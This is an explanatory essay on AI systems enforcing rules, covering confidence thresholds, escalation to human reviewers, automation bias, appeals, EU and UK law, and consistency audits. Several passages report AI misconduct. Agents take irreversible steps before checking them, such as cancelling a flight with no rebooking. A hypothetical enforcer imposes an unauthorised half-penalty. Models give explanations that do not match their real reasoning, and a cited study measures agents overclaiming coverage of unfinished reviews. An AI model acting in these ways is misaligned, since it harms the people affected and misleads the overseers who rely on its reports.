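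A policy owner can partly correct a model's overconfidence using cases the owner has already decided. Hu (2026) found in *Safety-Flag* that six open-weight models were all overconfident when they moderated content. Rescaling each model's probabilities with a single number cut the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The verdicts stayed the same, but rescaling would change which cases cross a fixed threshold, and so which ones a human sees.

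Setting the costs is a policy decision. A removal threshold of 0.8 means that, at the margin, the platform accepts one wrongful removal for every four correct ones. Yadav's main example reverses the priorities, with a cost of 5 for a missed violation, 1 for a wrongful removal and 0.5 for a review. A system with those costs would remove posts once *p* passed 0.5 and leave them alone only below 0.1. The policy owner should choose and publish the costs rather than leave them to an engineer or model supplier tuning the software.

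Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an error from the customers a business would lose because of it. This is understandable for a company, but it leaves out the harm to a user who unfairly loses a post and stays on the platform. It would be a very poor measure for a benefits agency, because claimants can't go elsewhere.

The calculation so far also assumes that reviewers always agree with the authorised interpreter. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) gives a more general formula, which charges the system for the human's errors as well as the machine's. Suppose reviewers get 10 percent of cases wrong, whether or not the post is a violation. A review then costs

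0.3 + 0.1*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.7 − 0.3*p*,

and the range worth escalating shrinks from 0.3–0.925 to about 0.54–0.89. If reviewers err in more than about 31 percent of cases, no post is worth escalating at these prices. A policy owner therefore has to measure its reviewers' errors before it can set the thresholds.

### Answering only when confident

Researchers call the general method selective prediction. A system answers when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers. A stricter threshold usually reduces errors but also lowers coverage.

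Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, added a statistical guarantee. Their models judged which of two texts people would prefer. The models' own confidence ratings were unreliable, so the researchers simulated different human annotators. They showed the model five preferences from one annotator and asked it to judge the new pair, then repeated this with examples from four others. Confidence was the average probability of the leading answer across the five runs, so it fell when the simulated annotators disagreed. With GPT-4 Turbo, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement with people from about 22 percentage points to 9.5 on one benchmark.

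The researchers set the confidence threshold using a few hundred cases with known human answers. They started with a very strict threshold and gradually loosened it, stopping before the highest plausible rate of disagreement with the human answers exceeded the user's limit. A small model judged each pair first. If its confidence was too low, the pair went to a larger model, and then to GPT-4 Turbo if that model's confidence was also too low. The system abstained if GPT-4 Turbo's confidence was too low as well.

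With a target of 80 percent agreement with people on comparisons of chatbot replies, the system answered 79.1 percent of cases. With a target of 85 percent, it answered 63.2 percent. On summaries, with a target of 90 percent, it answered 55.7 percent. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on about 78 percent of the chatbot comparisons when it answered every case, so the method reached levels of agreement that the strongest model alone did not.

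The guarantee applies to the system's answers on average, not to each one. At the 80 percent target, the system would answer about 79 cases in 100 and could contradict the human majority in 16 of them. The guarantee also holds only with a chosen probability, 90 percent in these experiments, and assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The method passed a test on replies from chatbots missing from the original sample. A change in the rule is a bigger problem, because the old human answers may then be wrong.

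Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used much stronger models in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. They paired GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a cheap service that returns a decision and its probability but no explanation. They accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence was at least 0.9 and otherwise escalated the case to GPT-6. On 1,610 comparisons of two answers, the pair escalated 31 percent and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41 percent of the fee. The escalation rate ranged from 25 percent on a broad set of comparisons to 65 percent on hard questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so a policy owner who borrows someone else's threshold can't expect the same workload.

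Li and colleagues also found a kind of task on which the models' confidence was useless. When models had to spot false statements in general prose without a reference text, three of them agreed with human labels only 54 to 56 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, yet their average confidence was between 91 and 96 percent. No confidence threshold can make a system like that reliable. Deciding whether an insult is harassment also involves no reference text, so an enforcer's confidence in such cases needs testing before anyone relies on it.

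A second model also has limits as a checker. On the hard questions, GPT-6 repeated 15 of JEV's 75 errors, so escalating those cases to GPT-6 would not have corrected them.

Human review can also cost more than it saves. Bachar and colleagues trained a small model to predict when a moderation model was wrong, using the moderation model's probabilities, stated confidence and "inconclusive" answers. In a test of about 900 cases with GPT-4o mini, they report that escalating by the best simple measure of confidence sent 331 cases to review and cost $132, while never escalating would have cost $127. Their model reduced escalations to 148 and the cost to $38.

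The drop in escalations is impressive, but the $38 total is misleading. Their formula leaves out the cost of any error a reviewer catches, then subtracts that cost again. If the saving from each caught error is counted only once, the total is roughly $123, hardly less than the cost of never escalating. They set the cost of a review at 64 percent of the cost of an error, so a review could save money only when the model was more likely to be wrong than right.

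### When people disagree with each other

Guarantees like the one in *Trust or Escalate* treat the majority's answer as correct, which makes sense if nearly everyone agrees. But suppose ten annotators split six to four on whether a crude insult is harassment. A model that gives the majority's answer agrees with only six people, and another ten might have split the other way. The model would still be correct under the guarantee, although nobody with authority has decided what "harassment" means.

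In these cases *p* is easy to misread. A value of 0.5 may mean that what happened is unclear to the model, or that the facts are clear but half of all people would call the post a violation. Sending the second kind of case to one reviewer replaces the model's arbitrary choice with a person's. It should go to the policy owner instead, as a question about the rule.

Jung and colleagues' system tended to abstain on contested cases. On average, 82 percent of annotators chose the majority answer in cases where it abstained, compared with 90 percent where it answered. But in Yadav's study, the cheap model's confidence was no better than chance at predicting which comments divided human raters, and its confidence was often highest on sarcasm and coded insults.

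Yadav found a better signal by asking the model narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat, an insult or obscene, and measuring how uncertain it was across the answers. This identified contested comments fairly well, though the advantage disappeared on a separate collection about hate speech. It was no better than random selection at finding comments where automatic action would risk serious errors. The model's ordinary confidence was better at finding those, partly because its probabilities happened to be skewed in a helpful way. A platform that wants to find unclear rules and prevent serious errors therefore needs two signals, and probably two queues.

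The same problem affects the choice of a model. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, note that a person who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable must still pick one on an ordinary form, and a model that picks the other looks mistaken. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the model chosen by the usual validation method performed 34 percent worse than the one chosen after allowing for several reasonable answers. They recommend letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. Policy owners could use the same form to find where their rules permit both outcomes.

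Average agreement can also be high when a system's errors fall mostly on one group. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that models' judgments of abusive language diverged from those of particular demographic groups, whatever the model's size or design. A system could meet a guarantee of 90 percent agreement while misjudging every post from a community that wrote no more than a tenth of the posts. A policy owner should check agreement separately for the groups its rule affects most.

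### Ten million decisions a day

An escalation threshold that looks sensible for one case may require more reviewers than a platform can employ. Suppose a platform makes 10 million decisions a day and escalates 2 percent of them, or 200,000. At two minutes each, the reviews take about 6,700 hours, so if each reviewer works six hours a day, the platform needs about 1,100 reviewers every day. If reviewers work five days a week, it has to employ over 1,500, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Each additional percentage point of escalation adds about 550 reviewers to the daily shift.

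These numbers are why sending questions about the rule to the policy owner matters so much. If 30 percent of the escalations depend on the same unclear phrase, one authoritative answer saves 60,000 reviews a day, the work of about 330 people.

Real platforms have even less spare reviewing capacity. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. They explain that platforms commonly use two fixed thresholds, as in the example above, and that these fail when the number of posts or available reviewers changes. If escalations at the imaginary platform rose from 2 to 3 percent for a week, its queue would grow by 100,000 cases a day and reach 700,000 by the end of the week, or three and a half days' work for the whole team.

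Lykouris and Weng propose that a post should enter the review queue only if the expected harm of leaving it to the machine outweighs the delay it causes for other posts. In the earlier example, congestion raises the expected harm a review must prevent to be worthwhile. If that threshold doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the range worth escalating shrinks to 0.6–0.85, and at a threshold of 0.8 it disappears. Their model assumes that reviewers always judge posts correctly, so it probably overstates the value of sending a post to review.

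This is efficient but inconsistent, since two people who post the same words may get different treatment because one of them posted on a busy day. A policy owner can limit the inconsistency by deciding in advance what happens to each type of case when no reviewer is free. It can also rank cases by how much harm a delay would do. Most of a post's readers may see it within hours, so a review next week would do almost no good, whereas a claimant without income is worse off every day. The agency shouldn't let the enforcer refuse every claim that it can't get reviewed, because claimants would then suffer for the agency's shortage of staff.

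Even when the review queue is crowded, an agent should reserve part of it for cases that help the system learn. Lykouris and Weng note that a system that selects which cases people review also selects the data later used to correct it. If reviewers see only borderline posts, nobody will discover the other posts on which the model is confident but wrong.

### Mild, reversible and authorised

When an enforcer can't wait for an answer, it may have an option between doing nothing and imposing the full penalty. Suppose a platform's policy also allows a warning screen that readers can click through. Say the screen does 0.5 units of harm if the post is innocent and 0.3 if it is a violation, because some readers will still see it. With no reviewer available, the screen has the least expected harm whenever *p* is between about 0.42 and 0.92. Over most of that range, leaving the post up would carry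 a serious risk of a missed violation, or removing it would carry a serious risk of a wrongful removal.

The enforcer should generally choose the mildest measure that prevents the harm while the question is open, and prefer one it can undo. Mild and reversible aren't the same thing. A permanent note on a claimant's file may seem mild but follow her for years. An agency can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, but the repayment won't reverse an eviction caused by the missed payments. A temporary measure also needs an end date, or a "pending" case can turn into a punishment that nobody decided to impose.

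Current agents can't be relied on to notice in time that a step is irreversible. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, in which an agent should act in one version and refuse or ask in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs, and 13 models managed fewer than half. Some agents noticed the problem only after acting. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one would cancel, find no suitable seat and report the failure, leaving the traveller with no flight.

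Newer models may do better, but Liu and colleagues found that skill at completing tasks was largely independent of knowing when not to act. It is safer to build restraint into the software, so that an enforcer can't stop a payment or delete an account until it has recorded the facts it relied on and checked for unanswered questions.

An enforcer that prefers mild measures can still use only those the rule allows. Suppose an agency's rule allows only two outcomes, continuing a benefit or stopping it. The enforcer doubts the claimant's excuse but thinks stopping the payment is harsh, so it halves the payment. The rule doesn't permit halving, so the enforcer has no discretion to do it, even though it looks humane and one could argue that the power to stop a benefit includes the power to stop half. The claimant couldn't have known this could happen, and the agency may have no procedure for appealing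 against it.

The compromise also penalizes more people, though it looks generous. With only two outcomes available, an enforcer that isn't convinced a claimant broke the rule has to keep paying her in full. Once it can halve payments, it can penalize people even when the evidence is too weak for the full penalty, and many of them will lose money they would otherwise have kept. Likewise, a platform's enforcer that hides posts from search or demands apologies when it can't justify removal will penalize many users it would otherwise have left alone. If the permitted outcomes are too harsh or too few, the enforcer should report that to the policy owner, who can add a milder one and tell people about it before anyone uses it.

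## What human review and appeal add

Handing a case to a person helps only if that person decides it better than the enforcer would have. Many governments assume that the person will. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world and concluded that little evidence supported them. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials remain free to override the machine, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

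Green argues that reviewers fail in two opposite ways. Some show automation bias, which means they defer to an automated system and check less carefully than they would without it. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they really were. Other reviewers override selectively, rejecting the system's advice in the wrong cases. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green considers both the frequent overrides and the racial disparity harmful. The harm of the overrides is debatable, since a judge may properly weigh things that a score leaves out, but the disparity is much harder to defend.

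Both failures stem from how agencies divide the work. They adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes. Staff sometimes can, and Green cites an evaluation in which child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk-scoring tool's errors. But most of this evidence concerns scores and alerts. A language model also supplies an argument, which gives a reviewer more to check and may be more persuasive.

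### Reviewers and language models

Some older experiments may exaggerate automation bias because they used online workers with no stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work.

Medical experiments are less reassuring about experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent and 20 percent correctly.

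Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. One group got the advice unaltered and scored 84.9 percent. The other got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3 percent. Since the advice was wrong in only half the cases, the drop on those cases was probably about twice the difference between the two scores. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether bad advice was worse than none.

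A reviewer may also know less than the model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared members of the public with GPT-5-mini on questions of knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. The model was right on 68.9 percent of the questions, and a majority of the human reviewers was right on 49.9 percent. The best way of dividing the questions between them raised accuracy to 69.3 percent, a gain too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, and the model's confidence was a poor predictor of which ones.

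Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. This raised human accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the model alone. Accuracy rose 17.4 points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. People also tended to choose the first suggestion, even when the second was correct. The reviewers improved mostly by adopting the model's correct answers, which an agency could use without paying for review.

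### When review helped

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer benefit from human review at Google DeepMind. Human reviewers and an AI fact-checker judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. The fact-checker was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, and a majority vote of the reviewers was right on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the reviewers were right 71.3 percent of the time and the fact-checker 60.5 percent. Sending only those sentences to the reviewers raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

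The researchers then varied what reviewers of the uncertain sentences could see. Reviewers who saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict did better than unaided reviewers where it was right and worse where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. When reviewers saw only search results and quotations from web pages, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent where the fact-checker was right and didn't fall where it was wrong. Overall accuracy with this help reached 91.3 percent. Practice may explain part of the gain, because the helped reviewers worked later than the unaided ones. In a further round with more experienced reviewers, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

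Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar contrast when 162 people checked answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The groups' overall accuracy was similar, between 81 and 86 percent, but they differed greatly in the kind of mistake they made. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's accuracy and acceptance rates.

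| What the reviewer saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 40% | 2% |

People who saw the explanation worked quickly and rarely rejected a good answer, but they missed most of the bad ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to explanations, because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the false ones. But an AI agent does much the same thing when it writes up its own enforcement decision.

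A recommendation can still help if the reviewer can check it quickly. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for a Los Angeles court that must check debt claims against more than a dozen legal requirements. It gives a recommendation on each requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the case file, which averages 55 pages. In a controlled study, 66 law students were 6 percent more accurate and 26 percent faster with the assistant than without it. The gains were largest on requirements that involved a long search. This result is weak evidence about vague rules, because a highlighted date can settle whether a claim is too old, but a reviewer who reads a highlighted sentence from a claimant's letter must still judge whether she had good cause.

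The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when correcting took extra effort. A form that lets reviewers agree with one click but requires a written explanation for disagreement will therefore encourage agreement. A single reviewer is also an unreliable standard. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found that, on two content policies, the majority decision of three trained reviewers had an F1 score about three points higher than a single reviewer's. The best single models scored only modestly below that single reviewer.

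### What the enforcer should hand over

These results suggest that the reviewer should read the facts and record a provisional answer before seeing what the enforcer would have done. Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision before they saw an algorithm's suggestion improved the result.

Hiding the verdict makes reviewers less accurate when the verdict is right. In Jain and colleagues' study, reviewers were correct in 86 percent of such cases when they saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, and in 79 percent when they saw only evidence. If an enforcer were nearly always right about the cases it escalated, showing the verdict would be better, but then it would have little reason to escalate them. Showing reviewers the verdict after they give a provisional answer recovers some of the benefit, because they can go back to the file if the enforcer disagrees.

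The note also needs the clause that the enforcer relied on, the strongest opposite reading and whatever would change the result. For the flagged payment, it might look like this:

- Question: Does this payment have "no apparent lawful purpose", so that the bank must report it?
- Facts found: A customer who runs a bakery sent $38,000 to a foreign company registered five weeks earlier. Her largest previous payment abroad was $2,100. The payment reference is "oven deposit". Each fact links to the account record or the company register.
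- Facts missing: Nobody has asked her for an invoice. The register doesn't show what the company sells.
- Clause: The reporting rule. The doubt is about the word "apparent".
- Case for reporting: A purpose is apparent only if something besides the customer's own words supports it, and nothing in the file does.
- Case against reporting: A purpose is apparent if the customer has given one that fits her business. Bakeries buy ovens, and ovens are expensive.
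- What would change the result: An invoice from a working oven supplier would remove the doubt on either reading. Proof that the company sells no ovens would require a report on either reading.
- Sealed until the reviewer records a provisional answer: The enforcer would report the payment, because it adopted the first reading. Its answer stayed the same when the file was reworded and changed under the second reading.

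The open part of the note gives both cases neutral labels, because calling one "the opposite reading" would reveal the verdict. It also shows the reviewer that the bank should ask for an invoice before anyone argues about what "apparent" means. If the customer has no invoice, the reviewer can decide this payment, but whoever speaks for the policy owner should decide what the word means for later payments.

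There is only weak evidence that showing people arguments for both sides makes them more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and an invented language, and let them consult a chatbot that was right three times out of four. People who first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers did better than the other participants on the questions it got wrong, but they were no more accurate overall. Neither group did better than the chatbot alone. The chatbot was a 2023 model, and newer ones may argue better for both true and false answers. A better reason to show a reviewer the opposite reading of a rule is that they need to see both readings to choose between them.

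### Who appeals

Review happens when the enforcer or its owner is in doubt, but the person affected can appeal even when the enforcer was confident and wrong. An appeal can also bring in facts that were never in the file. For example, the woman whose car broke down may be the only person who knows that no bus runs near her home.

But appeals help only people who contest a decision. Green points out that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for a review, and that the harm continues while those who do ask are waiting. The Los Angeles debt cases show that silence is weak evidence that a decision was right. According to Worledge and colleagues, only 6 percent of defendants in such cases respond. The researchers audited 188 default judgments and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10 percent involved a creditor who had asked for too much, and 32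 percent contained errors that needed correcting before judgment. Failing to answer a lawsuit isn't the same as failing to appeal, but in both situations the people who stay silent include many with a good case.

A low appeal rate is not evidence of accuracy. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 5 percent of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, and 1 percent of the others, the agency receives 140 appeals, a rate of 1.4 percent. If the 50 wrongly refused claimants who appeal all win and the others lose, 36 percent of appeals succeed. The true error rate is 10 percent, but no one could calculate it from either figure. The agency could also lower its appeal rate by making the appeal form harder to find, which would not make its decisions more accurate.

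Some mistakes will never lead to an appeal. A claimant who is wrongly paid money has no reason to complain, and a bank generally isn't allowed to tell a customer that it has reported her payment as suspicious. To find such errors, the policy owner has to check a random sample of uncontested decisions.

### Reasons that did the work

A claimant who appeals will usually answer the reason she was given, so her appeal is wasted if that reason didn't affect the decision. Suppose the agency writes that it refused her claim because she sent no proof of the breakdown. She sends a receipt from the garage, but the enforcer refuses her again because its actual reason was that she had missed three earlier appointments.

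Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and models' explanations are often unfaithful. The assistant built by Worledge and colleagues cites documents instead of describing its own reasoning, partly because a 2023 study by Turpin and others showed that models' explanations need not match the reasoning behind their answers. The 2026 experiments by Nunes and colleagues suggest the same problem with vague rules, since a rule's purpose affected models' answers but their written reasoning seldom mentioned it. Unfaithful explanations can also mislead reviewers. Green cites evidence that people trust an algorithm more when it comes with an explanation, even one with no basis in how the algorithm works.

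The reason an agent gives for a decision should be the one that actually decided the case, because other people rely on it. Those affected use it to decide whether to appeal and what to submit, and the policy owner uses it to decide what to fix. If the reason is also stored as a precedent, later enforcers will follow it even if it didn't decide the first case. Human judges are arguably not held to this standard, since a judge may decide on instinct and find the legal grounds afterwards, and a higher court checks only whether those grounds support the result. The comparison is fair when a reviewer decides the whole case afresh, because the original reason then hardly matters, but most people affected by a decision never reach such a review.

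An agency can test an AI enforcer's stated reason more easily than anyone can test a judge's, because it can add the garage receipt to the file and run the case again. If the enforcer still refuses, the missing receipt wasn't the whole reason. Passing the test doesn't prove the explanation is complete, but an enforcer that fails it shouldn't send the letter. The line in the handover note about what would change the result is useful partly because the bank can test it this way before a reviewer reads it.

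### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

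The article doesn't define how much a person has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. Official European guidance, which Green quotes, says that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice partly addressed this by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An official who approves 300 refusals an hour is probably providing only token oversight, but the article sets no minimum review time or rate of disagreement.

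Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act is more specific about reasons. A service that removes or demotes a user's post, or suspends an account, must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement has to include the facts relied on, the legal or contractual ground, why the content breaches it, any use of automated means and how to seek redress. A platform that removed the crude insult would have to explain why one message was harassment under its terms. The article doesn't require anyone to check whether the stated reasons actually led to the decision.

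Article 20 of the same act requires online platforms, apart from most small ones, to handle complaints about such decisions. Under Article 20(6), appropriately qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means. The article leaves open how closely staff must supervise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles: a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. A platform could argue that a human on the loop is enough, even if no one ever reads most of the disputed posts.

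Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The act's high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. But people who are aware of automation bias can still give in to it, as the trained physicians did, and the article sets no maximum error rate for reviewers.

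These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that was published on July 24 and took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. The new date for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, including benefits, is December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk systems embedded in products, it is August 2, 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

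The United Kingdom has moved towards allowing more automation. On February 5, 2026, its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards. An organisation may now make most significant decisions automatically if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

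Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. They could matter a great deal for "good cause", because many claimants will say they missed an appointment through illness. If a British agency's enforcer relied on a letter about a claimant's illness, the agency would need either the claimant's explicit consent or a legal basis that meets further conditions, unless a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement" but leaves "meaningful" largely undefined. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A minister may also make regulations that declare what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

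Under these provisions, an organisation can rely on reviewers without first proving that they catch mistakes. Green would require a government agency to publish such evidence, and to obtain public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. Without that evidence, the reviewer may mainly serve to take the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. An agency can gather the evidence at little expense by slipping a few decisions it knows to be wrong into the review queue, as the experimenters did, and counting how many its staff overturn.

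## Measuring whether an AI enforcer is consistent

The agency can also plant test cases in the enforcer's own queue. It can check for consistency without knowing the right answers, because identical letters should get the same answer.

### The human comparison

People also fail this test, so an enforcer's score is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein measure human inconsistency with a noise audit, in which many professionals decide the same cases independently. Executives at one insurance company expected two underwriters' premiums for the same customer to differ by about 10 percent, but the median difference was 55 percent.

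*Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to cancer treatment, sets out its terms. Bias is the average error, and noise is unwanted variation between judgments that should be identical. Level noise comes from clerks who are stricter or more lenient than their colleagues across the board. Pattern noise comes from clerks who react differently to particular cases, such as one who is hard on car trouble but soft on illness. It includes occasion noise, as when a tired clerk decides differently on a Friday afternoon. The two main parts add up as squares:

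system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Suppose clerks decide how many days to suspend a benefit, with level noise of 6 days and pattern noise of 8. System noise is then √(36 + 64), or 10 days. If the agency trained every clerk to be equally strict on average, the 8 days of pattern noise would remain.

When an agency replaces its clerks with one model, the only noise left is occasion noise, where the same judge decides the same case differently at different times. Differences between judges reappear when the agency changes models. A fair audit therefore has a model decide the same files twice and compares its consistency with that of a clerk who decides them twice, some months apart. It also compares the disagreement between two models with the disagreement between two clerks.

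### Seven tests

An auditor could run these tests on 300 of the agency's past cases. Many should be close calls, where models are least consistent, but the auditor should report those separately. Otherwise, the results will make everyday decisions look less consistent than they are.

| Test | What the auditor changes | Right result | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | Same answer | Random variation |
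| Reword | The wording of the letter or the rule, but not its meaning | Same answer | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| Reorder | The order of rules, exceptions or evidence | Same answer | Sensitivity to position |
| Swap a trait | A name, dialect or other detail that is irrelevant under the rule | Same answer | Possible discrimination |
| Change a fact | Something that matters, such as when the car broke down | Different answer | Neglect of the facts or the rule |
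| Change the model | The supplier or version | Same answer | Dependence on the choice of model |
| Plant a case | A case that the policy owner has already decided | The policy owner's answer | Steady errors that repetition can't expose |

The auditor has to start by giving the AI the same case several times, to measure how often its answer changes even when the input is identical. Without that baseline, the auditor can't tell whether changing a name or substituting a synonym caused a different answer.

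### Repeating the same case

A model can give different answers to the same question even when its version is fixed and its temperature is set to zero, though engineers often assume it won't. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models judge the same chatbot replies ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13 percent of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5 and 10 percent. In the cases where Gemini's verdict changed at all, it changed about 40 percent of the time, which implies that only about one case in eight was unstable.

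Gemini's overall ranking of the chatbots hardly changed between runs, because the flips mostly cancelled out. A steady monthly refusal rate could similarly mislead an agency if chance determines which borderline claimants lose their money.

Judging the same cases repeatedly can also show which part of a rule is unclear. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 reports from AI agents that had left a review unfinished. It decided whether each agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it or claimed to have covered everything. It gave the same verdict in all eight runs on 91.1 percent of the reports. Of the other 69 reports, 43 involved the line between failing to mention the gap and claiming full coverage, so a policy owner could remove much of the variation by defining that line better.

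### Changing the words and changing the rule

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) ran several of the tests on a task close to an enforcer's. Models judged whether an AI agent's conduct complied with a written safety policy. The researchers rewrote the policy by restructuring its sentences, replacing words with synonyms, or moving its exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite kept the original meaning. The researchers counted how often verdicts flipped after a rewrite and subtracted the flips that occurred when they merely repeated the original prompt. They also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

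The figures below are percentages of verdicts. A negative figure means that a rewrite produced fewer flips than repetition did.

| Model | Flips on repetition | Added by all rewrites | Added by moving exceptions | Flips from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
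| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

After a rewrite, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash each changed 8 or 9 percent of their verdicts. Nearly all of GPT's changes were ordinary variation between runs, while nearly all of Gemini's were due to the wording. Running the model several times and taking the majority answer would therefore help with GPT, but it would do little for Gemini, which would mostly repeat the same answer for the same wording.

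Moving the exceptions was the most disruptive rewrite for three of the five models. In one case, an agent had correctly refused a plainly illegal request. The judge wrongly called the refusal unsafe every time under the original policy, but called it safe when the exceptions came first, even though none of them applied. Irrelevant additions such as version numbers and committee notes also changed 2.5 to 10.5 percent of verdicts, mostly towards "unsafe".

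The last column matters because an enforcer that refused every claim would pass the first four tests perfectly. In the agency's audit, if a letter saying the car broke down on the morning of the appointment succeeds, one saying it broke down a month earlier should usually fail. Under the lenient policy, GPT-5.6 Sol changed 118 verdicts, all correctly from unsafe to safe.

In Weng and colleagues' tests, the lenient policy changed at least 32 percent of verdicts and no equivalent rewrite added much more than 10, so the figures don't support their conclusion that models react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". A more worrying result is that between 18 and 43 percent of the flips after rewrites that kept the policy's meaning occurred in clear cases, where they can't be blamed on vagueness.

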